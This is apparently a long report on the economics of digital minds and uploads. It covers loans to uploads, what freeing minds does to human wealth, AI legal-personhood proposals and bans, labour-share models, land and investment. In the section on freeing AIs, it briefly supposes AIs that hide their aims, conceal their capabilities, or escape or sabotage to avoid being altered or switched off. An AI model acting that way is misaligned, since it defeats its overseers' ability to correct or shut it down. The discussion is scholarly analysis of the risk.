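Humans can collect part of uploads' income without owning them. Hanson argued that a large fraction of upload wages could go towards repaying loans if uploads compete with one another enough and the law does not restrict investors too much. He wanted lenders to be able to refuse any upload whose fellow copies had deliberately defaulted, or to lend to a whole family of copies at once. He also thought the financing might involve more risk sharing than a simple loan, and so resemble a joint investment.

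When there is a surplus, the type of contract affects who gets it. A lender who charges the market rate of 50 per cent gets 50 a year on a machine that cost 100, and the borrower keeps the surplus of 10. An investor who takes a share of the borrower's income instead can get some of the surplus. If thousands of equally able minds would welcome being copied and only a few investors have money, the investors could demand nearly all the surplus. They would then collect almost as much as an owner, even though the mind would be legally free.

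Ordinary protections for debtors would reduce what these investors could collect. A human worker can quit her job, and bankruptcy releases her from most debts. If digital minds had the same rights, no lender could count on taking everything a mind earned above its upkeep forever. This would help free minds build wealth, but it would also make lenders more reluctant to finance new copies.

Human lenders would also have digital competitors. Hanson notes that the money for a copy might come from the original upload, who knows the borrower's abilities and character better than any bank. As families of copies grew richer, they could finance their own growth and keep the interest within the family. The early demand for human loans might not last, so humans who wanted to keep earning income from their wealth would need to own hardware or shares in productive firms.

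### The balance sheet of freeing a mind

An investor who requires 50 per cent a year will pay 20 for a steady income of 10 a year. A mind with a surplus of 10 a year is therefore worth 20 to its owner, in addition to the machine, which is worth 100. If a court frees the mind without compensation, the owner loses the 20 but keeps the machine.

Hanson's 1994 accounting counts the ability to work as wealth, so the mind gains the 20 that the owner lost. Total wealth stays the same, and the human share falls. On an ordinary balance sheet, which leaves out a person's own future wages, human wealth still falls by 20 immediately, but the mind's recorded wealth starts at zero.

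The outcome depends on how much the freed mind saves. If it invests its whole surplus, it owns assets worth about 2,950 after ten years. Its former owner would have had about 2,970 from keeping the mind and reinvesting the same income, so nearly all of that growth goes to the mind instead. If the mind spends its surplus every year, it accumulates nothing. Recorded wealth is then lower than it would have been, but humans still own all of it.

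The share of all wealth that changes hands when minds are freed depends on how much of owners' income comes from the surpluses of owned minds. If those surpluses make up a fifth of all income from wealth, freeing every mind transfers a fifth of all wealth on Hanson's accounting, whether the return is 5 per cent or 500. If humans had owned everything, their share would immediately fall to 80 per cent. A gap of five percentage points between the two groups' growth rates would take about 64 years to reduce the human share from 99 per cent to 80 per cent.

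At subsistence wages, by contrast, freeing digital minds transfers no income from their owners, because the minds earn no surplus over their upkeep. Freedom threatens the human share mainly where digital minds earn a surplus and can expect to keep earning it. If competition reduces the surplus by 50 per cent a year, the mind in the example is worth only 10, because its buyer gets a shrinking income. The longer owners in such an economy wait to free the minds they own, the less they lose by doing so.

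If a court frees one copy of a mind, a company that keeps the master copy needs only another machine to make a replacement, so it loses very little apart from any competition from the freed copy. A ban on owning that kind of mind would cost the company far more, because it would lose the surplus on every copy it might ever make. Most of the value of owning digital minds therefore lies in the right to keep making copies that have no claim to their own wages.

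Compensation changes who bears the loss. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, the government paid slave owners £20 million and the formerly enslaved nothing. If governments used taxes on humans to compensate the owners of digital minds, the owners would recover their losses, but humans as a group would still be 20 poorer for each mind in the example. If the mind had to buy its own freedom for 20, borrowed at 50 per cent, the interest would be 10 a year, which is its entire surplus. The mind would be legally free, but human wealth would not change.

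### What emancipation did to recorded wealth

In 1860, enslaved people made up roughly a fifth of the recorded wealth of the United States. That year's census counted nearly 4 million enslaved people. At an average price of around $800, a common estimate, they were worth a little over $3 billion to their owners. The census valued all property in the country, including enslaved people, at about $16 billion.

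Emancipation removed that fifth from recorded wealth. In Mississippi, where more than half the population had been enslaved, recorded wealth fell from about $607 million in 1860 to about $209 million in 1870. The state's roughly 437,000 enslaved people had been worth some $350 million at the same average price, so emancipation could account for most of the fall, with war damage and lower land prices also contributing. The freed people gained control of their own labour, but the census did not count a free person's ability to work as property. Statistics collected after digital minds are freed could similarly show a large loss for humans and hardly any gain for the digital minds.

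Landowners kept their land, and most freed people started with none. Many became sharecroppers, who farmed someone else's land in return for part of the crop. Their economic position was like that of digital minds that rent their hardware, although violence and discriminatory laws also held sharecroppers back. Their experience suggests that freedom alone may do little to raise a group's share of wealth when its former owners keep the other assets it needs to work.

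The comparison with slavery fails because digital minds can be copied. Enslaved people were expensive partly because owners could not produce more adult workers on demand, and Congress had banned the import of enslaved people from 1808. If owners could have copied a skilled worker for the cost of a machine, competition would have pushed the price of such a worker towards that cost. The figure of a fifth therefore shows how much of a country's wealth can consist of owned workers when labour is scarce, but it is a poor forecast for an economy full of cheap copies. As an accounting figure, it also leaves out the wrong done to the enslaved.

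### The case for freeing AIs

Uploads would probably demand their own freedom. People who favour freeing AI systems built from scratch often argue that doing so would make humans safer. An AI with its own aims has a reason to hide them or escape if someone can alter it or switch it off at will. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it could pursue its aims openly by working and trading, and it would have something to lose. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have argued for giving AIs such rights on these grounds.

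Supporters of AI property rights say that the cost would be small if AIs shared human aims, because such AIs could give their income to the people they care about. In the balance-sheet example, the 20 would move to the mind, which would then give the income back to humans. But the safety argument concerns AIs whose aims differ from ours, and they would presumably keep the money. Freeing AIs therefore costs humans the most in the cases where the safety argument for doing so is strongest. Humans could still be better off freeing them if the alternative is theft or sabotage.

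Freedom might also make a mind more productive. Suppose the mind produces a surplus of 10 a year when an owner takes everything, and 25 when it works for itself and stops hiding what it can do. The mind could agree to pay its former owner 12 a year for ever. At a 50 per cent return, the owner's claim is worth 24, more than the 20 he gave up, and the mind's remaining income is worth 26. Humans are now richer, but the mind owns more than half of the value. A purely selfish owner would accept this trade, but a government trying to preserve the human share might forbid it.

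The legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that identifiable humans would own and an AI would manage. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would give the AI manager a secure digital certificate, without which the company could not legally act, and the manager could delegate limited powers to other AIs.

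The proposal is mainly about liability. AIs copy, merge and vanish so easily that a court may be unable to tell which one caused a harm. Arbel and colleagues argue that control of property would sort AIs into stable units. AIs need computing power and money for nearly any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp would share control only with AIs whose goals they trusted. A-corps that chose badly would lose their money and fail. The survivors would pursue coherent goals, generally matching those of their top managers.

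Humans would own every A-corp, so their wealth share on paper could remain at 100 per cent. However, owning a company is valuable because its owners can eventually take money out of it or replace its managers. If an A-corp's managers reinvested all its profits in their own projects, and its owners could not realistically remove them, the company would still count as human wealth but humans would get little use from it. A stable human share is therefore weak evidence that humans control their wealth when AIs manage most of it.

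### Who owns what an AI earns today

*Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023) explains that only persons can sign contracts or file lawsuits, and that the law recognises humans and artificial persons such as corporations. An AI system is neither, so the money it earns normally belongs to the person or company that operates it.

Cases are harder when nobody can tell who owns an AI. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that writes issues, collects subscriptions and pays its bills after all record of its owner has been lost. He argues that old rules of property law can handle such systems. If someone can trace the AI to its creator, the doctrine of accession should give the creator what the AI produces, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. If nobody can, and the software runs on rented cloud servers, ownership should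 go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it.

Fagan is responding to a worry from the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested that nobody owns an AI agent that another AI agent created without instructions. People could then renounce their AIs to avoid tax and keep using their services. An ownerless AI that paid no tax could also undercut businesses that do pay. Fagan wants governments or charities to pay bounties for capturing ownerless AIs that would not otherwise be worth taking over.

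Under his approach, an abandoned AI belongs to the next person who takes control of it, so its earnings return to human wealth. An AI can be free in the sense that matters here only if the law recognises it as an owner or gives it secure control of something that can own property.

A company with money, no human owner and software in charge would be the closest thing to a free AI that existing law might permit. Gervais and Nay pointed out that some American states allow a limited liability company, or LLC, to have no owner, for example after all its members have died. An AI could run such a company, and since courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed, one permissive state might be enough for it to operate across the country.

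Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, is less permissive. The Delaware Code defines an LLC as having one or more members, and Arbel and colleagues note that directors of Delaware corporations must be natural persons. According to Government Technology, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that an AI probably could not start an LLC because the process requires human involvement.

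She has since proposed a new kind of company for AI agents to run. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which could own property, take on debts and sue in its own name at its agent's direction. Each AIC would have a single member, who must keep it adequately capitalised but would otherwise be liable for its debts only in cases of fraud or wilful lawbreaking. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) compares the member to an equity owner. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027.

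In this report's terms, an AIC is a company run by an owned mind. Under the plan, the AI agent would own nothing, because the assets would belong to the company and the company to its member, although WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that the agent would be able to own assets. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a June draft, would limit AICs to a 30-month trial. Every participant would have to be an organisation formed under Delaware law and swear that it could shut its agent down.

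Critics mostly worry about who would pay when such a company causes harm. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the plan could shield powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility. The member could then keep the profits while victims and creditors bore any losses beyond the company's capital, which would be an unwelcome way to add to human wealth.

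Other states are moving to prevent AI from owning property. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri among the states that have passed or considered similar measures. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. A Missouri bill goes further and would bar AI from owning property, being anyone's spouse, or serving as a manager or director of a company, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

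Many of these lawmakers want to stop businesses from blaming their software. The Missouri bill would make an AI's owner or user responsible for any harm it causes. In October 2025, California enacted a law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously (Random Lengths News, *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI*, 2025). A Kentucky lawmaker wants criminals who use AI to remain responsible for their crimes (Buczek, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, 2026). Holding owners responsible for an AI's conduct fits with letting them keep its earnings.

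If bans on AI personhood lasted and spread everywhere, humans' legal share of wealth could not fall. Hoel and Aguirre would go further and require natural persons to control AI systems, because they fear that even limited rights, including companies with no humans in them, would lead to human disempowerment. But legislators passed the present bans when AI systems had little political support and no obvious need for property, and they could repeal those bans. A rival jurisdiction could also attract business by offering AIs more freedom, and Delaware's officials give this risk as one reason for acting first.

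### People who upload take their wealth with them

The biological share of wealth can also fall because people upload. If a woman with $1 million uploads and keeps her savings, $1 million moves from the biological total to the digital one, though neither she nor her neighbours are any poorer.

This could happen quickly. Suppose that humans own 99 per cent of wealth, that human and digital wealth would otherwise grow at the same rate, and that people who hold 2 per cent of the remaining human wealth upload each year. The human share falls by about two percentage points in the first year and reaches half after 34 years. Uploading lowers the share from the start, whereas a gap in growth rates hardly changes it at first.

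The people most eager to upload would probably be old or dying, and older people tend to be richer. Their wealth now passes to their heirs when they die, but if they uploaded, they might keep it indefinitely. Their children would then lose out on an inheritance, though a version of their parent would still be alive. Even if very many poor people uploaded, biological humans' share of wealth would barely change. Hanson told io9 that charity from uploads to humans might focus on offering them the chance to upload.

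Whether wealth passes from biological humans to uploads also depends on whether scanning destroys the original brain. If the brain is unharmed, the original and the upload both have a claim to the same property. If the original kept everything, as in Hanson's example of the copied lawyer, the wealth would stay with a biological human. If scanning destroys the brain, which Hanson thinks some people would accept, only the upload is left to claim the property.

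The biological share of wealth can fall because people upload or because minds that were never human save faster, and the two causes have very different meanings. Counting former humans separately would distinguish them. Whoever compiles the figures would still have to decide how to classify copies of former humans, who remember being human but may never have had a human body.

Under present law, a person whose brain was destroyed in scanning would almost certainly be dead. Her estate would go to her heirs and the upload would own nothing, though before the scan she could put her money in a company or trust run for the upload's benefit. It is less clear whether bans on AI personhood would apply to the upload. The Delaware General Assembly's draft defines AI as a machine-based system that works towards human-defined objectives, and an upload who sets her own goals may not fit that description.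 Rich people would have a strong reason to settle the question before they uploaded, while they could still vote and pay lawyers, so they might become the most effective early campaigners for digital property rights.

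## Whether work, human-made services or land could hold up human income

The calculations so far assume that humans live on capital alone. That would be wrong if they could still sell their work or owned something that machines need and cannot make. Either would make their income depend less on how much they save and invest.

### When machines raise wages and when they lower them

Suppose a delivery takes one hour of loading and one hour of driving, and customers pay $60 for it. A driver who does both earns at most $30 an hour. If a machine loads the van for $10, she can complete a delivery every hour and earn up to $50 an hour. The loading machine *complements* her, because it makes an hour of her driving worth more. If another machine can drive for $10 an hour, it is a *substitute* for her, and nobody will pay her more than that to drive.

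Even a complement raises her pay only if customers want enough extra deliveries. If the price of a delivery fell to $35 because drivers now complete twice as many, she would earn $25 an hour, less than before she had any help. Imas makes the same point to Patel about software engineers. Automating nine-tenths of a job can lead firms to hire more people, but only if lower prices bring in enough new business.

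Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models both machines that complement human labour and machines that replace it. Output depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital, which complement one another. Either humans or intelligent machines can supply the labour. While intelligent machines cost too much to build, humans do all the work and their wage is a fixed fraction of output per person, so cheaper computers raise wages by raising output. Once intelligent machines are worth building, investors build them until a machine worker earns no more than an ordinary computer. From then on, human wages fall with the price of computers.

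Hanson chose figures he considers conservative, including a computer price that halves every two years. Under these assumptions, the economy grows at 4.3 per cent a year before the switch and 45 per cent a year after it. In the ten years after the switch, output grows about 90-fold while the wage falls to 1/32 of its earlier level. A human who kept a fixed fraction of all capital would become far richer, but one who lived on her wage might no longer be able to afford food.

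The switch is so abrupt because that version treats all human jobs as alike. In another version, Hanson gives humans a larger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others. Computers take over the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and people move into the rest. Since every job complements every other, those people gain from automation elsewhere, and wages can rise for a long time. Wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices if there is a limit to how much better than computers humans can be at any job, but they can keep rising if there is no limit and the human advantage grows steeply enough from job to job.

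Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that wages will keep rising. In the interview, Imas recalls that David Ricardo worried in the 1820s that machines would put everyone out of work. Machines did take over the jobs of Ricardo's day, but the share of prime-age people in work is now the highest on record apart from the peak in 2000. Someone living in Hanson's model would see the same thing until shortly before wages fell. His paper does not establish when that would be. It cites his projection that the world economy would begin doubling every year or two around 2025, which has not happened.

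### What a worker is worth in computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less pessimistic about wages but reaches the same conclusion about shares. He assumes that machines can do any kind of work with enough computing power, or *compute*, and that its supply grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. An economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, unless the price of that work explodes. It can keep growing without more supplementary work; he suggests hospitality and crafts as examples.

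Restrepo proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, though humans may do some of it alongside them. Supplementary work may stay entirely human, because so many people are available to do it that their pay is too low to justify using compute instead.

A human wage then cannot exceed the value of the compute that would replace the worker. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing an accountant takes 100 units of compute, and each unit produces goods worth $500 a year. The accountant earns at most $50,000 a year. She can keep earning that forever, because the compute she saves is still useful elsewhere, but her pay does not rise when the economy becomes a thousand times larger. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before such machines existed, while labour's share of income falls to zero.

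He estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and all the computers in the world about 10^21. On those figures, the supply of compute would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold for machines to match the combined brainpower of eight billion people. Each doubling well beyond that point would roughly halve labour's share. Brainpower is only a crude measure of what it takes to replace a worker, and labour's share would fall sooner if software could do the same work with far less compute than a brain.

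Hanson and Restrepo disagree about wages because compute keeps its value in Restrepo's model and loses it in Hanson's. In Restrepo's model, compute ends up producing everything, so a unit of it is always worth the same amount of goods. In Hanson's, computers get cheaper much faster than factories and roads, so their number grows relative to everything else, and a worker who is worth a fixed number of computers gets poorer. This difference greatly affects people who live on wages but barely changes the human share.

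Some economists would reply that comparative advantage always leaves people something to do. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. Restrepo accepts that people would have work, but he points out that a vastly larger trading partner makes both kinds of goods for itself and so sets their relative price. The smaller partner can sell at that price but cannot raise it.

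Patel doubts that firms would always buy human work even when it looked cheap, because they would organise production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people cannot read. One slow or unreliable human in the process could spoil the finished product. Trammell agrees, and compares this to today's reluctance to give part of a job to an AI that does it less well than a person.

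### People who want people

The argument so far assumes that buyers care only about results. Restrepo considers the objection that a therapist or doctor provides a human touch, and answers that enough compute could make up for its absence. He asks whether a parent would really keep a sick child from a far better artificial doctor because it lacked that touch. This is persuasive for medicine, because the patient wants to get well, but less so for chess, where programs have long been stronger than people and spectators still spend more to watch people play.

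In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson replies to Trammell and Patel that humans will still want other humans. He says nobody will impress a lover with flawless robot-made goods, so courtship alone could support an economy of things valued because a person made them. He also expects good AI art to make human art more desirable. He accuses Trammell and Patel of assuming only the worse half of human nature, arguing that if people still envy those who own more even when machines meet every material need, they will presumably still want each other's company and work.

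I find the accusation fair, but it shows only that some people would have customers. Thompson's historical example is weaker. In 1810, 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1 per cent did. People moved into kinds of work that nobody had foreseen and that machines could not do. Under full automation, the only such work left is work that buyers want done by a human because they value the human involvement itself.

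Imas calls this the relational sector and thinks ballerinas are the wrong example of it. A doctor might lose every task except telling patients their diagnosis and offering support, but would still have a job if patients would pay more to hear it from a person. He describes an experiment in which people spent real money on an art print made by either a person or an AI. When buyers believed that only one copy existed, they valued the person's print much more than the AI's. When they believed there were 500 copies, the value of the person's print fell sharply, while that of the AI's print did not change.

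Imas thinks the buyer of a unique print feels a connection with the artist, and that mass production destroys this connection. If so, human work could stay scarce no matter how much technology its makers use. But prints are only one product, and their buyers live in an economy where human work is still everywhere. Imas says nobody has collected the data needed to settle this, such as how much customers would pay to keep a person in each part of each job.

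### How a weak preference could dominate spending

A taste for human work need not be strong to matter. Trammell shows this with a small model in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods she has and L is the amount of human work. Machine-made goods can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only up to 1. She could live happily without any human work.

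Each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before. The number of workers per person cannot grow, so suppose L stays at 1 while robots build more robots and K keeps rising. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to what one more unit adds to satisfaction, which gives these results:

| Machine-made goods per person | Satisfaction from one more unit of them | Satisfaction from one more unit of human work | Part of spending that goes to human work |
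|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

In this model, a tenfold increase in machine-made goods makes them so cheap that people spend almost all their money on one another's work. Human work is also a luxury. At the prices in the middle row, someone with less than about 38 per cent of the average budget buys none of it, while the very rich spend about five-sixths of their money on it.

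Trammell thinks standard growth models leave out this possibility because they treat consumer goods and machines as a single output, all made in the same way. Robots could make robots without human help while people still wanted human singers. Human labour would then still limit the supply of what people most wanted to buy, even though it no longer limited growth.

The result holds only if people tire of machine-made goods quickly. Spending on these goods falls relative to spending on human work only if doubling their quantity cuts the value of one more unit by more than half. With a smaller drop, machine-made goods take a growing share of spending.

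### Why Trammell does not believe his own example

Trammell expects labour's share to approach zero in the long run, largely because he thinks people will keep inventing new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could use, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people now spend it on cars and smartphones, and still spend a negligible share on singers. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today. The company could make as much or as little of it as it liked, but other firms kept inventing new drinks.

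Some evidence from the recent past supports this. Trammell cites the economist Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce, and that machines have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both should have raised labour's share of income, yet it fell because firms found so many new uses for capital. Imas is less sure that it fell, citing research that finds no decline when the accounting rules are kept the same.

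Human work would also compete for spending with other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products. Mining already accounts for 1.2 per cent of American GDP, more than twice the total wages of everyone in arts, entertainment and recreation. Contests such as lawsuits and wars can also absorb unlimited spending. If every litigant doubles their legal budget, a given amount of legal help may be worth half as much, but total spending on legal help does not fall. If the larger army nearly always wins, military spending could take a growing share of income however many robots there are.

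The time it takes to enjoy human services also limits demand for them. The better the alternatives, the more people give up by spending an evening watching a human performer. Most people would turn down even a free ticket to a film they expected to find mediocre. Trammell changes the model so that an hour with a human is an hour away from machine-made pleasures, and once those are good enough, people don't want human services even for free. But that version assumes the first hour with a human is worth no more than the hundredth. If the first hour with an old friend or a great singer is worth much more, people would still want a little human company and might pay a lot for it.

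Trammell also answers Thompson's point about status. Rich people can show off by hiring human servants, but they can also do it by owning rocket companies or simply by being richer than their rivals. Those who compete through investment end up with most of the money, so their tastes determine most of what the economy produces.

In the interview, Imas argues that evolution might preserve the taste for human company, since people who prefer AI companions are less likely to find a mate. Patel replies that this depends on how people reproduce by then. Trammell concedes that labour's share of income could go either way, and I don't think the evidence allows anyone to say more. The growth models that predict a labour share of zero do so partly because they leave out the taste for human company, which is the only thing that could prevent that outcome.

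### When humans pay humans

Even if Thompson is right and labour's share stays high, the human share of wealth could still collapse, because uploads would be workers too and could earn nearly all the wages. The human share can also collapse when every worker is a biological human.

Humans could earn most of their income by selling services to one another and still lose their share of wealth just as fast. Suppose humans own 90 units of wealth, digital minds own 10, and all wealth earns 50 per cent a year. Humans spend 4.5 of their 45 units of capital income on machine-made goods and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows at 45 per cent. Digital minds reinvest everything, so theirs grows at 50 per cent. If humans also pay one another 30 units a year for concerts, therapy and coffee, wages make up 30 of the 80 units of total income, a labour share of 37.5 per cent. Human wealth still grows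 at 45 per cent, because these payments only move money between humans. If they paid one another 300 units a year, labour's share would be 86 per cent, and the human share of wealth would fall at the same rate.

A singer who owns no capital could still earn a living by performing for neighbours who do, and could save enough to buy some. Human services might therefore prevent a great deal of poverty without slowing the decline in humans' share of wealth.

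A human who buys a factory from a digital mind at a fair price is no poorer afterwards, so Patel's worry about money leaking to the machines needs correcting. Humans in the example lose ground because they spend 4.5 on machine-made goods and use those goods up. They would lose ground just as fast if other humans owned every factory that made them.

Selling work to digital minds does bring wealth in, because humans give up only their time. The human share would hold at 90 per cent if digital minds spent about 9 per cent of their income on human work and humans saved all of it. If digital minds always spent 1 per cent, the human share would fall to 10 per cent and stay there. If they spent 0.1 per cent, it would settle at 1 per cent.

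For humans to keep their share of wealth, payments to them would have to grow as fast as digital wealth. The number of humans for hire would hardly change, so the price of an hour of human work would have to double about every 17 months for as long as growth continued.

### Whether digital minds would be customers

Imas sees no reason to expect an autonomous AI with a welfare of its own to prefer dealing with humans. Somebody could design an AI to value human work, but an AI that spent its money on human work would fall behind others that reinvested theirs.

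Uploads are more promising customers because they start out with human tastes. An upload might have a biological husband or follow a football team with biological players. In his 2001 model, Hanson allowed that being served by a real human could carry status. If such services kept labour's share at 5 per cent, human wages in his example would grow as fast as total output, about 30 per cent a year. But the 5 per cent is an assumption, and Hanson had human customers in mind.

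Uploads could also get human company from one another. They would see other uploads as people who can sing, listen and commiserate, and an upload would cost much less to keep than someone with a body. Biological humans would have an advantage only where the customer cared about the body itself, and customers who live in virtual reality would have little use for a physical worker such as a barista.

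The speed of uploads would also make human services less attractive to them. For an upload running at a thousand times human speed, an hour with a human therapist would feel like about six weeks. It could slow itself down for the appointment, but its colleagues would meanwhile get through six weeks of work. The richest uploads would probably be the least interested in human services, since they would have become rich by reinvesting nearly everything they earned. Uploads on subsistence wages could not afford such services.

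The law might require digital minds to hire humans even if they had no preference for human work. A digital mind that wanted to run a Delaware corporation, for example, would need a human on its board. Imas expects licences and rules about responsibility to keep people in some jobs that AI could do. Trammell thinks such rules would be temporary, because political systems run by AI would eventually outcompete those that insisted on human judges and legislators. While the rules lasted, billions of people could sign for digital minds, and competition would keep the fee low unless the law restricted who could sign.

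### Land and energy

Humans who could not sell their labour might still own things that machines need. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income. This share was much higher in the distant past and shows few signs of recovering, partly because people find ways to use less land when it is expensive. Including urban land would raise the figure, but cities are expensive mainly because people want to be near other people. The price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most homeowners therefore own very little of what a robot economy would need.

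Land has an advantage for people who find it hard to save. If rents remain 5 per cent of all income, humans who own all the land could spend all the rent and their income would still grow as fast as the economy, because nobody can respond to high rents by making more land. By contrast, humans who owned machines and spent all their income would get no richer.

Land owners' share of wealth still depends on how much of their return they save. If rents grow at 45 per cent a year and investors require a return of 50 per cent, land sells for 20 times its yearly rent. An owner who spends all her rent therefore spends a tenth of her total return, like the humans in the example above. The other nine-tenths is the rise in the land's price, which she saves automatically unless she sells or borrows against the land.

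Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to stay low, perhaps for a long time, and then climb towards 100 per cent as solar panels and robot factories fill up the available space. Another factory would then be nearly worthless without somewhere to put it, so site owners could charge rent equal to almost everything the factories produced. If humans still owned all the sites, their share of income could recover even after they had lost nearly all their other wealth.

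For humans who owned no land, the same scarcity could be deadly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz speculate about how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny" that superhuman machines might bring. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food becomes scarce. In this case, a digital population would grow until land and energy became scarce.

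An average person today depends on roughly half an acre of cropland. Solar panels covering that land could supply about 80 kilowatts on average, enough to run 80 digital minds if each needed one kilowatt. Together, those minds could outbid her for the land even if each could pay only a little. If rents rose a hundredfold while her income rose tenfold, she could still go hungry even though gadgets were nearly free.

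Food made in factories would postpone this. A person eats about 100 watts' worth of food, so even if a factory wasted nine-tenths of its energy, feeding her would take only about one kilowatt, the same as running one digital mind. Korinek and Stiglitz also find that, under plausible conditions, governments could use taxes that do not distort the economy to compensate people who lose out. A tax on land is the usual example, because taxing land does not reduce the amount of it.

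### Whether early title would fix the share

Humans and their institutions now own nearly all owned land, so they could try to keep their share of wealth by holding on to it. But digital minds that foresaw a land shortage would bid for good sites long before it arrived. A human who sold at a fair price would be no poorer at first, but she would then own ordinary capital and have to reinvest most of her income to maintain her share. A ban on selling land to digital minds could prevent this, and owners could still lease out sites they didn't need. Even with a ban, a government could tax land so heavily that its owners had to give it up.

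Owning land on Earth might also do little to hold up human income if the machine economy expanded into space. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so humans could own every acre on Earth and still hold a negligible share of the energy supply.

Nobody owns land beyond Earth yet. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon or elsewhere in space, but since 2015 American law has allowed citizens to own the minerals they extract there. Rules like these favour whoever arrives first with working equipment, which would probably be robots, acting for themselves or for their owners.

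Governments could instead give every living person a claim on part of the solar system before anyone is able to use it. These claims would cost little to hand out now, because they are worth almost nothing, but they would be harder to enforce later. A human who owned an asteroid would collect rent only if someone could make the miners pay, and Trammell and Patel name outer space, along with international waters, as a place where capital might one day operate outside any country's jurisdiction.

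## Whether human investors could earn the same returns

Humans who cannot tell whether land, energy or robots will be scarce could own a little of each. Suppose a woman owns one millionth of every asset in the economy and reinvests all her income. Whenever somebody creates a new asset, she buys one millionth of it for one millionth of what it cost to make. She then keeps one millionth of all wealth permanently, whichever industries grow. She needs no talent for investing, and thinking faster does not help digital minds increase their share at her expense. If she spends a larger fraction of her income than they do, her share falls because of that spending, not because she earns lower returns.

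The condition about new assets is hard to meet. A successful company is worth far more than it cost to set up, and its founders usually keep much of the difference.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* describes a looser version of the idea, taken from an essay by a writer called No Set Gauge. In this version, once AI does all the work, including founding companies, everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers and so earns the same return. Relative wealth then stays roughly fixed however fast the economy grows. Alexander lists eight reasons to doubt this future, such as voters deciding to tax the rich, but none of them is that returns would be unequal.

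He does expect returns to be very unequal just beforehand, when shares in AI companies might rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else. Good advice may not help much then. He points out that IBM did not get rich from the computing revolution, nor Yahoo from the internet, and concludes that index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies, are safer than picking winners. People who held the wrong assets during the transition would be left with a smaller share of wealth for good.

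### How new kinds of capital could leave humans behind

In 2024, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared human owners of capital to landed aristocrats. He thinks index funds would not protect their share of wealth, and he argues that this share would shrink even if humans began with all the capital and everything stayed peaceful.

The new capital that he expects to outgrow the old might include digital minds, computing power and things nobody can yet name. Most of the growth would come from new firms, but an ordinary index fund buys a company only after it is large and listed. Some new firms would never need outside money. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and built an empire from its profits, so even a landowner who wanted to invest could not buy a share.

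AI founders would also know more than human investors about what their firms could earn. Suppose three AI firms each want to rent a machine, worth 60 a year to the first, 80 to the second and 100 to the third. A human owner with three machines who cannot tell the firms apart charges 60 for each. The second firm keeps 20 and the third keeps 40, and both can invest the money. Millidge notes that feudal landlords could take nearly everything tenants produced beyond what they needed to survive, because everyone knew roughly what a field yielded. But only the industrialist knew how productive a given factory site would be, so the landowner could not set a rent that took the whole gain.

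Copying weakens this part of the argument. If anyone can run a copy of the mind behind the third firm, copies will bid against one another until the rent approaches 100. The founders keep a surplus only while they have something that others cannot copy, such as a secret or a head start.

Millidge adds that even a small leak of wealth to newcomers compounds. How quickly it does so depends on the size of the leak. Suppose newcomers receive a fraction λ of all new wealth, and existing owners receive the rest in proportion to what they hold. When total wealth has grown X-fold, the original owners' share has fallen from 100 per cent to X^(−λ):

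| Part of new wealth that goes to newcomers | Original owners' share after thousandfold growth | After millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 87% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

Millidge illustrates the principle with a leak of 1 per cent, which would hardly matter on these assumptions. He thinks the true figure in today's economy is probably more than half, which would be devastating, but he gives no source.

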